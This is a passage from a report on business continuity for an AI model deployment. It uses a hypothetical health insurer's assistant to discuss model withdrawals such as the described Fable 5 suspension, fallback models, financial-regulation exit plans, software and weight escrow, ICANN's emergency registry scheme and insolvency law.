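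Embodied, the maker of the Moxie robot, released code later and under more pressure. Its *Closing FAQs* told parents that Moxie's functions depended on the cloud and could not run locally. The company offered no refunds, and its terms did not require it to give notice. Some weeks later it released OpenMoxie, a program that lets families run the robot from a home computer, and said its own servers would run no later than 30 January 2025.

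OpenMoxie, the released version, lacked some of the robot's newer activities and the app parents had used to manage it. HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug* explains that the original service had also included KidFilter, cloud software that kept conversations to topics suitable for children. In its *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied supplied the program "as is", without support or any assurance that it met consumer-protection rules. A parent who got the robot talking again would still have had to find out what, if anything, had replaced KidFilter. Deployers who switch to downloaded weights in an emergency have the same problem, because the model may be running long before anyone has rebuilt its filters.

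A new company, Moxie Robots, began redesigning the robot in 2025. It tells existing owners that it received none of their data, so the robot will not remember their child, and that it accepts no liability under Embodied's terms.

The insurer would have less trouble exporting its data than Nirvanix's customers did. If a conversation takes up 20 kilobytes, a year's 3.65 million conversations come to 73 gigabytes, which would download in under two hours at 100 megabits per second. IBM (2013) compared computing power to petrol, which a driver can buy at the next station if one is closed, and stored data to boxes in a lock-up. A hosted model is like petrol in that switching to another takes one line of code, but the insurer would need weeks to learn whether the new model is safe. It can do that work in advance only if it has already chosen the new model.

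### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic was not in financial trouble when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. It had released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group working on defensive cybersecurity.

The US Commerce Department's order arrived late on Friday 12 June. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States. Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

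The effect on customers depended on how they were using the model, according to the notice reproduced in 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. In Anthropic's own products, open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and new sessions ran on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8. Developers' requests to Fable 5 returned an error, and Anthropic asked developers to switch their software to another Claude model. If the insurer's assistant had been running on Fable 5, it would have stopped in the middle of members' conversations on a Friday evening.

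Anthropic could tell customers little about why the service was suspended or how long the suspension was likely to last. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Officials had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor because less capable models still on sale could produce the same results.

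Commentators disagreed about who was to blame. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who called the order "cartoonish". The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus replied, in effect, that Anthropic had advertised its models as dangerous and the government had believed it. Who was right makes little difference to a deployer, because Anthropic complied with the order even though it considered it mistaken, and its customers lost access to the model.

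Access returned in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The government lifted the export controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own platforms |
| Soon after | Fable 5 returned on the cloud services of AWS, Google and Microsoft |

Customers on Anthropic's own platforms were without Fable 5 for 19 days, and those who bought it through a cloud company waited a little longer. The damage was probably limited because the model was only three days old. A deployer that tests a model for several weeks before using it would not yet have put it into service. The same order against a model that had been on sale for a year would have stopped many more products, and more deployers would have lost the only model they had tested.

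McCann (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that the government could order another worldwide suspension without notice, because the case left the rules for using that power unsettled. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises both developers and customers to consider whether they need controls for checking the nationality of people who use their AI. A health insurer would find such checks awkward to introduce, and they would not have restored Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic had disabled it for everyone.

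### Why a restored model needs retesting

Fable 5 returned under the same name with different safeguards. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notification and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

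Some users complained within days that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding work, *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports. These complaints are anecdotal, and Fable 5 had blocked some biology questions since its launch, so they do not show how much the new classifier contributed. McCann still advises developers whose work comes near cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to expect more of their requests to go to Opus 4.8.

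The insurer's members ask about medicines, infections and test results, so its assistant could be affected. A test from before 12 June would have measured Fable 5 with the old classifier. After 1 July, some members might get their answers from Opus 4.8, which may respond differently to the insurer's instructions. The insurer's records would still list the product as running on Fable 5. If this happened in only one conversation in 200, the total score could stay almost the same, but those conversations would not be a random sample, since the classifier picks them by subject.

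Before switching back, the insurer should run its full test set on the restored model and compare the answers with those it saved in June. It should record which model produced each answer, wherever the interface reports this, and count how many cases the classifier diverts. If it diverts any about medication or self-harm, the insurer has to test Opus 4.8 on those subjects as well. The fallback is already working by then, so an insurer that is satisfied with it could reasonably wait a few more weeks before switching back.

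### Stopping the service or switching to a fallback

When a model becomes unavailable, the insurer can stop the assistant or switch to a fallback model that it has tested in advance. Stopping the assistant prevents harmful answers but leaves members without help. Over 19 days, the assistant would have handled 190,000 conversations. If the fallback gave a harmful answer in 0.1% of them, 190 conversations would be affected, and at 0.5% the number would be 950.

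The harm from switching the assistant off is harder to count. About 190 of those conversations would involve a member who showed signs of self-harm. Even a fallback that recognised only 90% of them would pass 171 to a nurse. With no assistant running, no one would pass them on. Other members might miss an appeal deadline or put off treatment because they could not find out whether their plan covered it.

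Suppose the insurer estimates that 0.3% of members who found the assistant closed would come to harm about as serious as that from a harmful answer. Closing it for 19 days would lead to 570 cases of harm. A fallback with a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% would cause 380 fewer cases, and one with a rate of 0.5% would cause 380 more. The insurer should switch to the fallback if its rate is below 0.3% and close the assistant if it is above.

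Nobody knows the 0.3% figure precisely, and some cases will be more severe than others. The calculation still shows which facts would change the decision. The most important is what members can do when the assistant is closed. If they can reach a person by phone within a few minutes, closing it causes much less harm. But at six minutes each, 10,000 conversations a day would take 1,000 hours of staff time, or more than 140 people working seven hours each, and few insurers have that many staff to spare.

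The insurer might have 12 staff who can take conversations, roughly enough for 500 a day at ten minutes each. It could send them the most sensitive subjects and leave billing questions and searches for a doctor to the fallback. If four-fifths of the harmful answers would have come from those 500 daily conversations, even the worse fallback would give 190 harmful answers over the 19 days instead of 950. The real reduction would be smaller, because the insurer has to sort conversations by menu choices or keywords, and both would miss a hint of despair in a question about a bill.

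The insurer also has to know the fallback's rate of harmful answers before the emergency. By the rule of three, 1,000 realistic conversations without a harmful answer support a rate below about 0.3%, which is only just good enough in this example. An untested fallback's rate could be anywhere in the range. If the insurer has no tested fallback, it should close the assistant and show members the crisis line number and the phone number of its own staff. It should then run its self-harm cases on a candidate model before letting members use that model.

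No one could have known on 12 June that the suspension would last 19 days, so the decision has to make sense for an unknown period. The two fallbacks would give ten and 50 harmful answers a day. An insurer might accept the one that gives 50 for a weekend while it hires temporary staff, but not for a month. The insurer should set a time to review the decision and name the person who can close the assistant if the nurses' daily sample looks worse than the tests did.

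### Designing the fallback

A fallback is useful only if it keeps running after the event that removes the main model. In June, another Claude model would have been enough, since the order named only two. In March, however, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which according to Kahn barred defence contractors from using any Anthropic model in government work. A contractor whose main model and fallback were both Claude models would have lost both at once.

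| Fallback | An order against one model | A ban on the provider | The provider closes | The cloud account fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same provider, through the same cloud | Works | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Another provider's model, through the same cloud | Works | Works | Works | Lost |
| Another provider's model, bought directly | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Downloaded weights on the insurer's own computers | Works | Works, if the ban does not cover the weights | Works | Works |

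Each option in the table requires more from the insurer than the one above it. A model from the same provider will probably need the fewest changes to the instructions. A second provider requires another contract and another privacy review, which the insurer must finish before sending anyone's health data there. With downloaded weights, the insurer must also supply the computers and filters. A sensible compromise is to keep a fallback model from a second provider and a simple page that works without any model. Deployers outside the United States have an extra reason to consider downloaded weights, because an export order could cut them off from several American companies on the same day.

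After a single error, the insurer's software can retry for a few seconds, because the provider may only be busy. If the provider reports that the model is unavailable, or if requests keep failing, the software should switch every conversation to the fallback and call the engineer on duty. It must not wait for an engineer to approve the switch if members are getting no reply in the meantime.

If the first model fails during a conversation, the fallback can read the conversation so far and continue, but it might miss a hint that the first model had begun to follow. It is therefore safer to send any open conversation that the model or a keyword has flagged straight to a nurse. With ten flagged conversations a day, there will seldom be more than one open at the moment of failure.

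The insurer may not be able to move all its traffic to the fallback at once. Other customers of the withdrawn model will be looking for a replacement that evening, and a provider may limit how many requests a little-used account can send. The insurer should arrange a limit that covers its busiest hour and check it with a load test. It should also send the fallback some requests every week so that access does not lapse through disuse, as it can on Bedrock.

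The fallback will get its own retirement notice, and the insurer must then test a successor for it. That roughly doubles the yearly work of testing models. To reduce this work, the insurer can test both models on the same 1,000 cases and consider the fallback for the main role at its next migration. It could also send the fallback 1% of ordinary conversations all year. This would expose members to a second model, but the insurer would learn at once if the connection broke, and its nurses would already know how the fallback tends to answer.

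### Exit plans in financial regulation

For several years, financial regulators have required companies to plan for losing a technology supplier, and their rules are the most developed model for an AI deployer to follow. The main one is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial companies. It does not cover the American health insurer in the example, but a comparable European insurer would have to comply unless it was very small.

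Article 28 of DORA requires an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a "critical or important function", meaning a function whose failure would seriously damage the company's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The company must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory duties or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It has to identify alternatives, write a plan for moving the service and its data, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. More detailed EU rules require the plan to be realistic and to cover long, unforeseen interruptions and the unexpected end of a contract.

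Article 30 requires the contract to let the customer recover its data in a usable format if the supplier becomes insolvent or closes. For critical functions, the supplier must also agree to keep providing the service during a transition period while the customer moves. Standard terms for AI models can fall short of this. Anthropic's commercial terms let it end the agreement on 30 days' notice, so a European insurer that wanted to use Claude for a critical function would probably need to negotiate a longer period.

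A transition clause would not have kept Fable 5 available, because a contract cannot oblige a company to disobey an export order. An insolvent provider may also be unable to pay for the transition it promised, as 2e2's customers found with their contracts. The exit plan therefore has to work without the provider's cooperation.

British regulators distinguish a planned exit from a "stressed exit", which follows the failure or insolvency of the supplier. Under a 2021 statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, a firm should have a documented plan for both kinds of exit from each material outsourcing arrangement and test it where possible. The statement took effect in March 2022. The PRA's main concern is that important services continue, and it does not prescribe how a firm should leave. It accepts temporary measures that would be unsuitable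 in the long run, including escrow, in which a third party holds the software for the customer.

Firms must also set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the longest disruption they can allow before customers suffer intolerable harm. Since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. Separate limits suit the insurer's assistant because its tasks differ so much in urgency. The insurer might tolerate a two-day gap in answering questions about claims but only a few minutes' gap in passing a suicidal member to a nurse, so only the handoff to the nurse would require an automatic fallback.

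### How the rules reach AI providers

DORA's definition of a technology service covers digital services that a company receives continuously through computer systems. A hosted model fits that description, although DORA does not mention language models. Most of the duties fall on the financial company, which remains responsible even if the provider fails. They affect the provider indirectly, when customers ask for the clauses that Article 30 requires.

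EU authorities supervise a supplier directly only if they designate it as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. If a European insurer bought Claude through AWS, EU authorities would therefore have directly supervised the cloud supplier but not the model supplier. The UK Treasury has a similar power to designate critical suppliers. Designation lets regulators examine how a supplier manages its risks, but it does not guarantee that any particular model will remain available.

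Whether the rules apply to an assistant depends largely on how the company classifies it. A bank might reasonably decide that a chatbot that gives opening hours is not a critical function and so needs no exit strategy under Article 28. The classification is harder for an insurer's assistant that a few members use when they are in danger. Its failure might hardly affect the insurer's finances but could severely harm those members. An insurer that looked only at revenue and the number of customers affected could leave its most serious risk out of the plan.

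The rules also barely address whether the replacement is as safe as the original. DORA's requirement to protect quality of service gives a supervisor some basis for asking about this. Still, a firm could switch models within its time limit and pass a continuity test even if the replacement missed twice as many at-risk members as the original. The insurer should add a safety pass mark for the replacement to the plan.

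### Rehearsing the plan

A written plan can show a deployer that it has too little time to migrate, but it can't provide more time. The NHS supplier that used UKCloud had already planned its migration and knew it needed three months, but it still had to rush the work when UKCloud collapsed. DORA requires firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year, and all but the smallest must include switches to backup systems in those tests.

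The insurer can begin with a discussion exercise. Someone announces that the model stopped at 5:21 pm on a Friday and that nobody knows when it will return. Participants must say who decides whether to switch to the second provider, who has the password for its account and how many nurses are working that evening. The exercise takes an afternoon and tends to reveal missing names and expired permissions, but it cannot test whether the software works.

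To test the fallback, the insurer has to cut off the main model. It should do this first in a copy of the system with no real members, then in the live system during a quiet hour. Engineers block the provider's address without sending the software any advance signal, and measure how long members wait for the fallback's first reply. They also check that open conversations continue, that the error triggers an alarm and that the nurses receive the right cases.

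An hour of live traffic contains about 420 conversations, and on average fewer than one will involve a member at risk. The insurer therefore has to add its own test conversations to the real ones, perhaps 20 in which the member hints at self-harm, and all 20 should reach a nurse. If the fallback's harmful-answer rate is 0.5%, it would also give real members about two harmful answers during the hour. The insurer should rehearse with members only after the fallback has passed its ordinary tests, and nurses should read the conversations as they happen.

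The exercise should include switching back to the main model, with its filters changed as Fable 5's were. Staff may want to do this as soon as the provider announces that service has resumed. The exercise should require them to produce the new test results first, and someone other than the engineer who wants to switch should approve those results.

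## Using escrow to keep a model or application running

Escrow can let a customer keep running the same software after its supplier has gone, whereas a fallback plan assumes that the deployer will switch to another model. A neutral company, the escrow agent, holds a copy of the software and gives it to the customer if agreed events occur. Ryan and Sweet (2024), whose employer sells escrow services, write in *Software Escrow* that businesses have bought this protection for ordinary software since the 1980s.

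Suppose the insurer had bought its assistant from a vendor with 20 employees instead of building it. The vendor wrote the software and the instructions, and it sends each conversation to a model that a large provider runs. If the vendor went bankrupt, the insurer would lose the assistant even though the model was still available.

### From deposit to release

The vendor, the insurer and the escrow agent sign one agreement. The vendor then deposits its source code, the human-readable text of the program, and everything else needed to build and run the service. According to Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from an escrow seller, the deposit includes build instructions, a list of outside components, passwords for cloud accounts and backups of the customer's data.

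The vendor has to keep the deposit up to date. Many escrow agents can now copy the code every day from the vendor's repository. Daily copying suits an AI product because the vendor may change a sentence in the assistant's instructions several times a month, and each change can affect how the assistant answers.

The agent can verify the deposit at several levels. The simplest check confirms that the files open and contain no viruses. In a full build, an engineer follows the vendor's instructions and tries to produce a working program. For a hosted service, the agent can also simulate the vendor's failure and restore the service from the deposited passwords, data and scripts. Codekeeper, another escrow seller, warns in *What is AI escrow?* that an AI deposit can pass a file check and still fail in use, for instance if some of the weights are missing.

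The agreement lists the events that allow a release. Escode's list includes insolvency, an end to support, a serious breach that the vendor fails to fix, a change of owner that weakens the customer's protection, and failure to update the deposit. For AI products, Codekeeper suggests adding the retirement of a model without enough time to switch, a price rise above an agreed limit, and a lasting fall in performance. Neither list includes a government order, so a customer that wants cover for a forced withdrawal would need to add one.

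To obtain the deposit, the insurer sends the agent a request, and the agent notifies the vendor in writing. The vendor then has a set period to argue that the release event never happened, as Codekeeper's *The Ultimate Guide to Software and Source Code Escrow* explains. The agent releases the deposit if the vendor raises no justified objection in time, but an objection may send the dispute to arbitration. With a two-week objection period, the insurer would be without the assistant for 140,000 conversations before it received any files. It can reduce the risk of a longer dispute by choosing release events that are easy to prove. A bankruptcy filing, for example, has a date and a case number, while the vendor could dispute whether its support was "inadequate".

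The insurer receives a licence to use the material but does not own it. Escode's standard terms limit that use to internal support and forbid resale. A vendor's lawyer could argue that an assistant for members does not count as internal support, so the licence should say that the insurer may use the material to serve its members. It should also say that the insurer may change the software and hire outsiders to run it. Whether the licence survives the vendor's bankruptcy depends partly on insolvency law.

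Escode quotes £750 to £1,250 to set up an escrow agreement, £1,400 to £1,850 a year to maintain it and from £1,500 to more than £15,000 for verification. The first year would cost between £3,650 and about £18,000, or more for a complicated system. The customer usually pays the annual fee, so the protection doesn't lapse when the vendor runs short of money.

### How often escrow works

There is little independent evidence on this. The law review article *Source Code Escrow* (Mezrich, 2001) argued that customers may not need escrow, partly because agents seldom release deposits and software has a short life. The article predates most hosted software, but its argument about short life applies even more strongly to AI models, which typically last 16 months.

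The other evidence comes from companies that sell escrow. In *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI*, Jordaan writes for Codekeeper that almost no deposits are complete or usable when the company first checks them. Codekeeper charges for such checks, so it benefits if customers believe this. Jordaan also gives no sample size and doesn't define "usable". Still, the claim is awkward for an escrow company to publish, because it implies that most customers who bought storage without verification got very little for their money.

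Some escrow releases succeed. In Escode's *The Case for Technology Escrow*, an escrow executive describes a publishing company that turned to escrowed code after its software developer had spent its funding. A seller will naturally choose a case that went well, so this example doesn't show how often releases succeed.

A customer that receives usable code may also struggle to use it. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* acknowledges that the customer may have no programmers, or none who understand the software, and that the documentation may be poor. It considers these problems easy to overcome by hiring people or sharing staff with other customers. That seems optimistic for a company whose assistant has just stopped working. Pillion, in *Contract Corner*, advises customers to ask whether a release would be an effective remedy before spending time negotiating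 for one.

A rough calculation can help the insurer decide. Suppose the vendor has a 5% chance of failing in any year, and the deposit has a 50% chance of working. Escrow would save the assistant once every 40 years on average. At about £3,000 a year for maintenance and a basic check, each save would cost £120,000. That is reasonable if rebuilding the assistant would take six months, but not if the insurer could buy a similar one in a fortnight.

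### What an AI deposit has to hold

Escrow sellers have begun to list what an AI deposit should contain. Escode's list includes the model's weights, training settings, descriptions of the training data, hardware requirements and keys for any outside model. Codekeeper adds instructions, the logic of AI agents and the connections to other systems. Ryan and Sweet stress that both the code and the data behind a language model should be in the deposit.

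These lists are aimed at getting the system to run again. None of them names safety filters or a record of known faults, and a system can run perfectly well without either. For the insurer's assistant to remain safe, the deposit needs all of the following:

| Item | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, or a working account with the company that runs the model | The assistant gives no answers |
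| Serving code and settings | The model runs but behaves differently, perhaps because the new software formats conversations in another way |
| Filters and their thresholds | Messages and answers that the old system blocked now get through |
| Instructions and the code that alerts a nurse | The model may answer kindly, but nobody follows up |
| Test cases with the old system's answers | Nobody can tell whether the restored system is as safe as the original |
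| List of known problems and workarounds | New engineers repeat old mistakes |
| Names of people who can run it, and the right to hire them | The files sit on a disk while the insurer recruits |

Vendors are probably most likely to leave the list of known problems out of the deposit, because their engineers know about many of these problems but haven't written them down. Suppose the vendor found that the model missed hints of self-harm in Spanish and added a keyword rule to catch them. An engineer who inherited the code might think the rule was unnecessary and delete it, unless a sentence in the deposit explained why it was there.

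If the deposit held only the weights, the insurer would be missing everything else in the table. If a member wrote that there was no point in going on, the model would reply, but no filter would screen the message or the reply, the model would have no instruction to give a crisis line number, and no software would pass the conversation to a nurse. The insurer would have to rebuild the missing parts and test them without the old answers for comparison.

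Verification should also cover safety. In Codekeeper's most thorough check, engineers rebuild the system in isolation and confirm that the model loads and the instructions and workflows run as expected. The insurer could pay to have the engineers also run its 100 self-harm conversations through the rebuilt system and compare the results with the live system's. If the live assistant alerts a nurse in 95 cases and the rebuilt one in 60, something is missing from the deposit, and the vendor is still operating and can find it.

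### When a small vendor depends on an outside model

The small vendor can deposit nearly everything in the table except the weights, which usually belong to the model's provider, as Codekeeper acknowledges. Even a vendor that has fine-tuned a licensed model may have no right to transfer the result. Many licences for such models are expressly non-transferable, according to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*.

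Escode suggests depositing the vendor's access key, but the key may not work when the insurer needs it. It belongs to the vendor's account, and a vendor that can't pay its staff has probably stopped paying its model bill too. The provider may also object if a company it has no contract with starts using the key. The insurer would do better to open its own account with the same provider in advance, as it would for a fallback model. After a release, its engineers would only have to replace the vendor's key with the insurer's.

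Escrow wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026, although Jordaan uses that shutdown to promote escrow. No customer had Fable 5's weights to deposit, and a deposited API key would have returned the same error as any other. Once a provider withdraws its model, software for switching between providers helps only customers with a tested fallback from another company, though Jordaan argues that it doesn't help at all.

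The provider may also retire the model while the code is in escrow, so the instructions in a year-old deposit may suit a model that is no longer available. The test cases are then the most valuable part of the deposit, because the insurer can use them to choose and tune a replacement.

### Why a frontier lab would refuse

A frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, has much stronger reasons to refuse escrow. Its weights are its product, so a thief who copied them would get in minutes what the lab spent years and enormous sums producing, and every deposit is another copy to guard. Escode advises customers to look for an escrow agent certified to ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. That may be adequate for payroll software, but a lab worried about foreign intelligence services would want much stronger protection.

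Escrow also creates a risk of misuse. A lab can block a user, add a filter or switch off a dangerous model on its own servers, but it loses these controls once a customer holds the weights. The customer, or anyone who stole its copy, could then remove the filters or train the model to stop refusing. A health insurer does not want to help anyone build a weapon, but it is also unlikely to guard the weights as well as the lab did.

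The lab also has more bargaining power than the customer. VITA's *Software access, ownership and license issues that may arise*, part of the state of Virginia's procurement manual, tells agencies that large contractors are less likely than small ones to offer escrow, and that escrow usually doesn't suit packaged software. A single insurer buys far less software than a state government, so it probably has less leverage. Baker Donelson reports that escrow of weights triggered by insolvency is becoming more common as vendors fail, but its advice concerns AI companies in general, many of which have smaller models and more reason to accommodate customers.

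### What a released model would cost to run

Suppose a lab agreed anyway, and the insurer received a model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, the parameters would fill one terabyte and take about 22 hours to download at 100 megabits per second.

The model has to fit in the memory of specialised processors. Eight processors with 141 gigabytes each have 1,128 in total, which leaves only 128 for everything else, including working memory that grows with each open conversation. Sixteen processors, with 2,256 gigabytes, are a safer assumption. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 per processor-hour, the annual cost is:

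16 processors × 8,760 hours × $2.50 = $350,400

Rental prices change often, so the insurer should use its own quote in the formula. Each dollar in the hourly price adds $140,160 a year, so the total at $4 an hour would be $560,640.

At the $2.50 price, the sixteen processors would cost $29,200 a month, compared with the $20,000 assumed earlier for the insurer's hosted model. Covering all 168 hours of the week would also take at least five engineers working ordinary shifts, who would cost $1 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each. Engineers on call from home would cost less. The insurer would also need processors for the filters and, ideally, a second set of sixteen in case the first failed.

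Customers of the same failed provider would benefit from sharing staff and processors. Ten customers could employ one team and keep the processors busier, as long as their licences allowed it. It would be wise to settle permission to share in the escrow agreement, because ten companies will struggle to negotiate quickly in an emergency.

Escrowing weights is much more practical for a small specialised model than for a frontier one. A model with 32 billion parameters, about as large as the one Verint chose for most of its work, needs 32 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and fits easily on one processor. At the same hourly price, the processor costs $21,900 a year.

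The assumption of one byte per parameter affects safety as well as cost. If the provider stored each parameter in two bytes, the original model would fill two terabytes, and the insurer would have to compress it to fit the budget above. Compression can change a model's answers slightly, so the insurer would have to run its safety cases on the compressed version.

### Other ways to keep a model

An open-weight model, one whose weights can be downloaded, gives the insurer most of what escrow would provide, without the wait. The insurer can build its filters and test the whole system before anything goes wrong. It may not need its own processors, because several hosting companies often run the same model. The insurer still has to read the licence. Baker Donelson notes that some of these licences restrict certain uses or limit the number of monthly users, and that a licence may end if the company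 holding it is sold.

Some OpenAI customers can arrange dedicated capacity, which lets OpenAI's engineers keep running the original model after its retirement. This offers little protection if OpenAI becomes insolvent, because the arrangement depends on the company staying in business.

| Option | After a retirement | After a forced withdrawal | After an insolvency | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
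| Escrow of a vendor's application | Tests and code help with the move to another model | Same | Works if the deposit is complete and the insurer can reach a model | The model is not included |
| Escrow of weights | Works only if the contract lists retirement as a release event | The order may also cover the released copy | Works after any dispute | Frontier labs are likely to refuse |
| Open-weight model | Keeps running | Keeps running, unless the order covers it | Keeps running | Insurer supplies filters and fixes |
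| Dedicated capacity | Works for as long as the contract lasts | Probably lost | Probably lost | No published price |
| Public release of weights at end of life | Works from the day of release | Unlikely to help | Works only if someone releases them | Nobody can undo it |

Some users have asked providers to publish the weights of models they retire. The provider would no longer pay to run the old model, researchers could study it, and any deployer that could afford the processors could keep its product unchanged. If people can already download equally capable models when a model is retired, publishing its weights may add little danger.

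A provider can't recall a released model from thousands of computers, though it can withdraw a hosted one within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Attackers can also study a released model for as long as they like, and the tricks they discover may work on its successor if the two share training methods. The provider would therefore have to judge dangers that no one has yet found. A lack of misuse while the model was hosted is weak evidence that releasing it is safe, since the filters may have prevented misuse.

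Waiting reduces this risk with little loss of safety. A provider could keep the weights for several years after retirement, have outsiders test the model without its filters, and publish it only if it added nothing to what was already available. But by then almost every deployer would have moved to another model, so a delayed release would help researchers far more than the insurer.

### A working scheme with someone to run the service

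Ordinary escrow leaves the customer to find computers, money and engineers. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, has a scheme that supplies all three. It covers registries, the companies that keep the master list of names under an ending such as .web. If a registry stopped working, every website and email address under its ending could stop working too.

ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026) with VeriSign for the .web domain shows how the scheme works. The registry deposits its data with an independent agent every day, including a complete copy each Sunday. Within 24 hours the agent checks that the deposit is complete and in the right format, and reports the result to ICANN. ICANN must approve the agent, and may pay the agent's fee if the registry doesn't.

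ICANN can demand release of the escrowed data if the registry files for bankruptcy, stops doing business normally or repeatedly misses deposits. The agent must make the data available within 24 hours of ICANN's written notice. Under the contract, the registry gets warnings and seven days to correct missed deposits, but it has no period to object after a bankruptcy notice. When the data is released, ICANN or a company it chooses automatically receives a permanent, free licence to use it to run the registry.

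ICANN has also arranged for standby organisations to take over a failing registry. Its *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* names three, from Canada, China and the United Kingdom. They take on five critical functions, such as directing internet traffic to the right address, but not extras such as web hosting. ICANN can call on them when a registry's failures exceed a fixed limit. Law Insider's *Emergency Thresholds* reproduces the limits, which include four hours of failure a week in the system that directs traffic and 24 hours a week in the public directory of domain owners.

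VeriSign must provide in advance a bank guarantee or cash deposit large enough to run the critical functions for three years if its contract ends within the first five years, or for one year if it ends in the sixth. Customers of 2e2 and UKCloud had to find such money after those companies collapsed. In 2023 ICANN refused to exempt companies that run a domain ending only for their own brand from this requirement, because there would be "no fund to draw from" if one failed, according to Domain Incite's *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures*.

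By July 2024, ICANN had used the scheme for seven endings, all of which the British operator Nominet took over:

| Ending | Taken over | Names in use | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| .wed | December 2017 | 39 | The business failed, and the registry switched off its directory for a week, apparently to trigger the rescue |
| .desi | October 2023 | Nearly 1,900 | The registry asked to stop |
| .nowruz | July 2024 | About a dozen | The company that ran its systems had ended their contract and was turning off services |
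| Four unlaunched endings from the .nowruz registry | July 2024 | None | Same cause |

The names kept working, as intended. But the failed registries had fewer than 2,000 names in total, so the scheme is untested on a large registry. The rescues also last longer than planned. ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* gives a target of 12 months, but by July 2024 Nominet had run .wed for more than six years without a permanent successor. ICANN also uses its power sparingly. The registry for .gdn, with about 11,000 names, passed the directory limit several times, and ICANN sent warnings instead of taking over.

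Domain names have a security feature, DNSSEC, that lets computers check whether an address is genuine. Nominet described .nowruz as the first emergency takeover completed with DNSSEC intact, and credited close cooperation with the outgoing provider. So in the two earlier cases, the service survived the handover but DNSSEC did not stay intact. An AI model transferred to a new operator could lose its filters in the same way, and its users might never notice.

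A similar scheme for AI would ease the frontier lab's main objection, because the weights would go to one or two well-guarded operators instead of to every customer. Deployers would use the running model, with its filters, without ever holding the weights. At the price used above, a three-year reserve for sixteen processors would cost about $1.05 million, excluding staff, and a provider with thousands of customers would need many times that.

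Copying the scheme for AI would still be difficult. A registry's data follows a public standard, so any competent operator can give the same answer to the same lookup, but an operator taking over an AI model would have to run safety tests to find out whether it behaved as before. ICANN can also insist on its terms because a registry needs a contract with it to operate, and no organisation has that power over AI providers.

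A cloud reseller such as AWS is the closest thing to a standby operator, because it already has the processors, engineers and paying customers. An insurer that buys through one can ask how long the reseller could keep the model running if the maker failed, and who would maintain the filters.

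## How insolvency law treats a provider's safety promises

Insolvency law exists mainly to divide what a failed company has left among its creditors, but it also helps determine whether a reseller or customer can keep using a failed provider's model. US law has special rules for customers' personal data, intellectual property licences and car recalls when a company goes bankrupt, but none for AI safety. Courts have decided almost no bankruptcy cases about AI assets, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), so a deployer has to reason from other industries.

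### From the filing to the sale

A provider usually starts insolvency proceedings by filing a petition with a bankruptcy court. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that the filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts all efforts to collect money from the provider. If the provider has stopped the monitoring it promised in its contract, the insurer can't sue or start arbitration without the court's permission. The insurer has to file a claim and wait with the other creditors.

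Regulators have more freedom because they can still go to court to enforce laws that protect public safety. They can also ask a judge to set a penalty, but they can't collect it outside the bankruptcy process. California's Attorney General could therefore still pursue a provider for breaking its published safety framework, though a $1 million penalty does little to deter a company that already can't pay its debts.

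In Chapter 11, the existing managers usually stay in charge, often on a budget agreed with the lender that finances the case. They need the court's approval to sell the business but not to make everyday decisions. Cutting the safety team or rewriting a public policy would probably count as an everyday decision, so the judge might never hear about it. In Chapter 7, the procedure for closing a company and selling what it owns, a trustee replaces the managers.

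Under 28 U.S.C. 959(b), whoever runs a business in bankruptcy must obey state law. A provider in Chapter 11 would still have to report critical safety incidents in California, for example. But the duty covers managing and operating property. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion* on the genetic-testing company 23andMe found that it does not govern the sale of a whole business. The opinion also cited an earlier decision that the duty does not apply to a company that is liquidating, so the statute gives the public least help when a provider is closing for good.

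The provider next decides whether to assume or reject each of its continuing contracts. Assuming a contract means keeping it and making good any past breach, and the provider can often transfer an assumed contract to a buyer. It has to assume or reject the whole contract, so it can't keep the insurer's fees and drop a promise of 90 days' notice. In Chapter 7, a contract is rejected automatically unless the trustee assumes it within 60 days.

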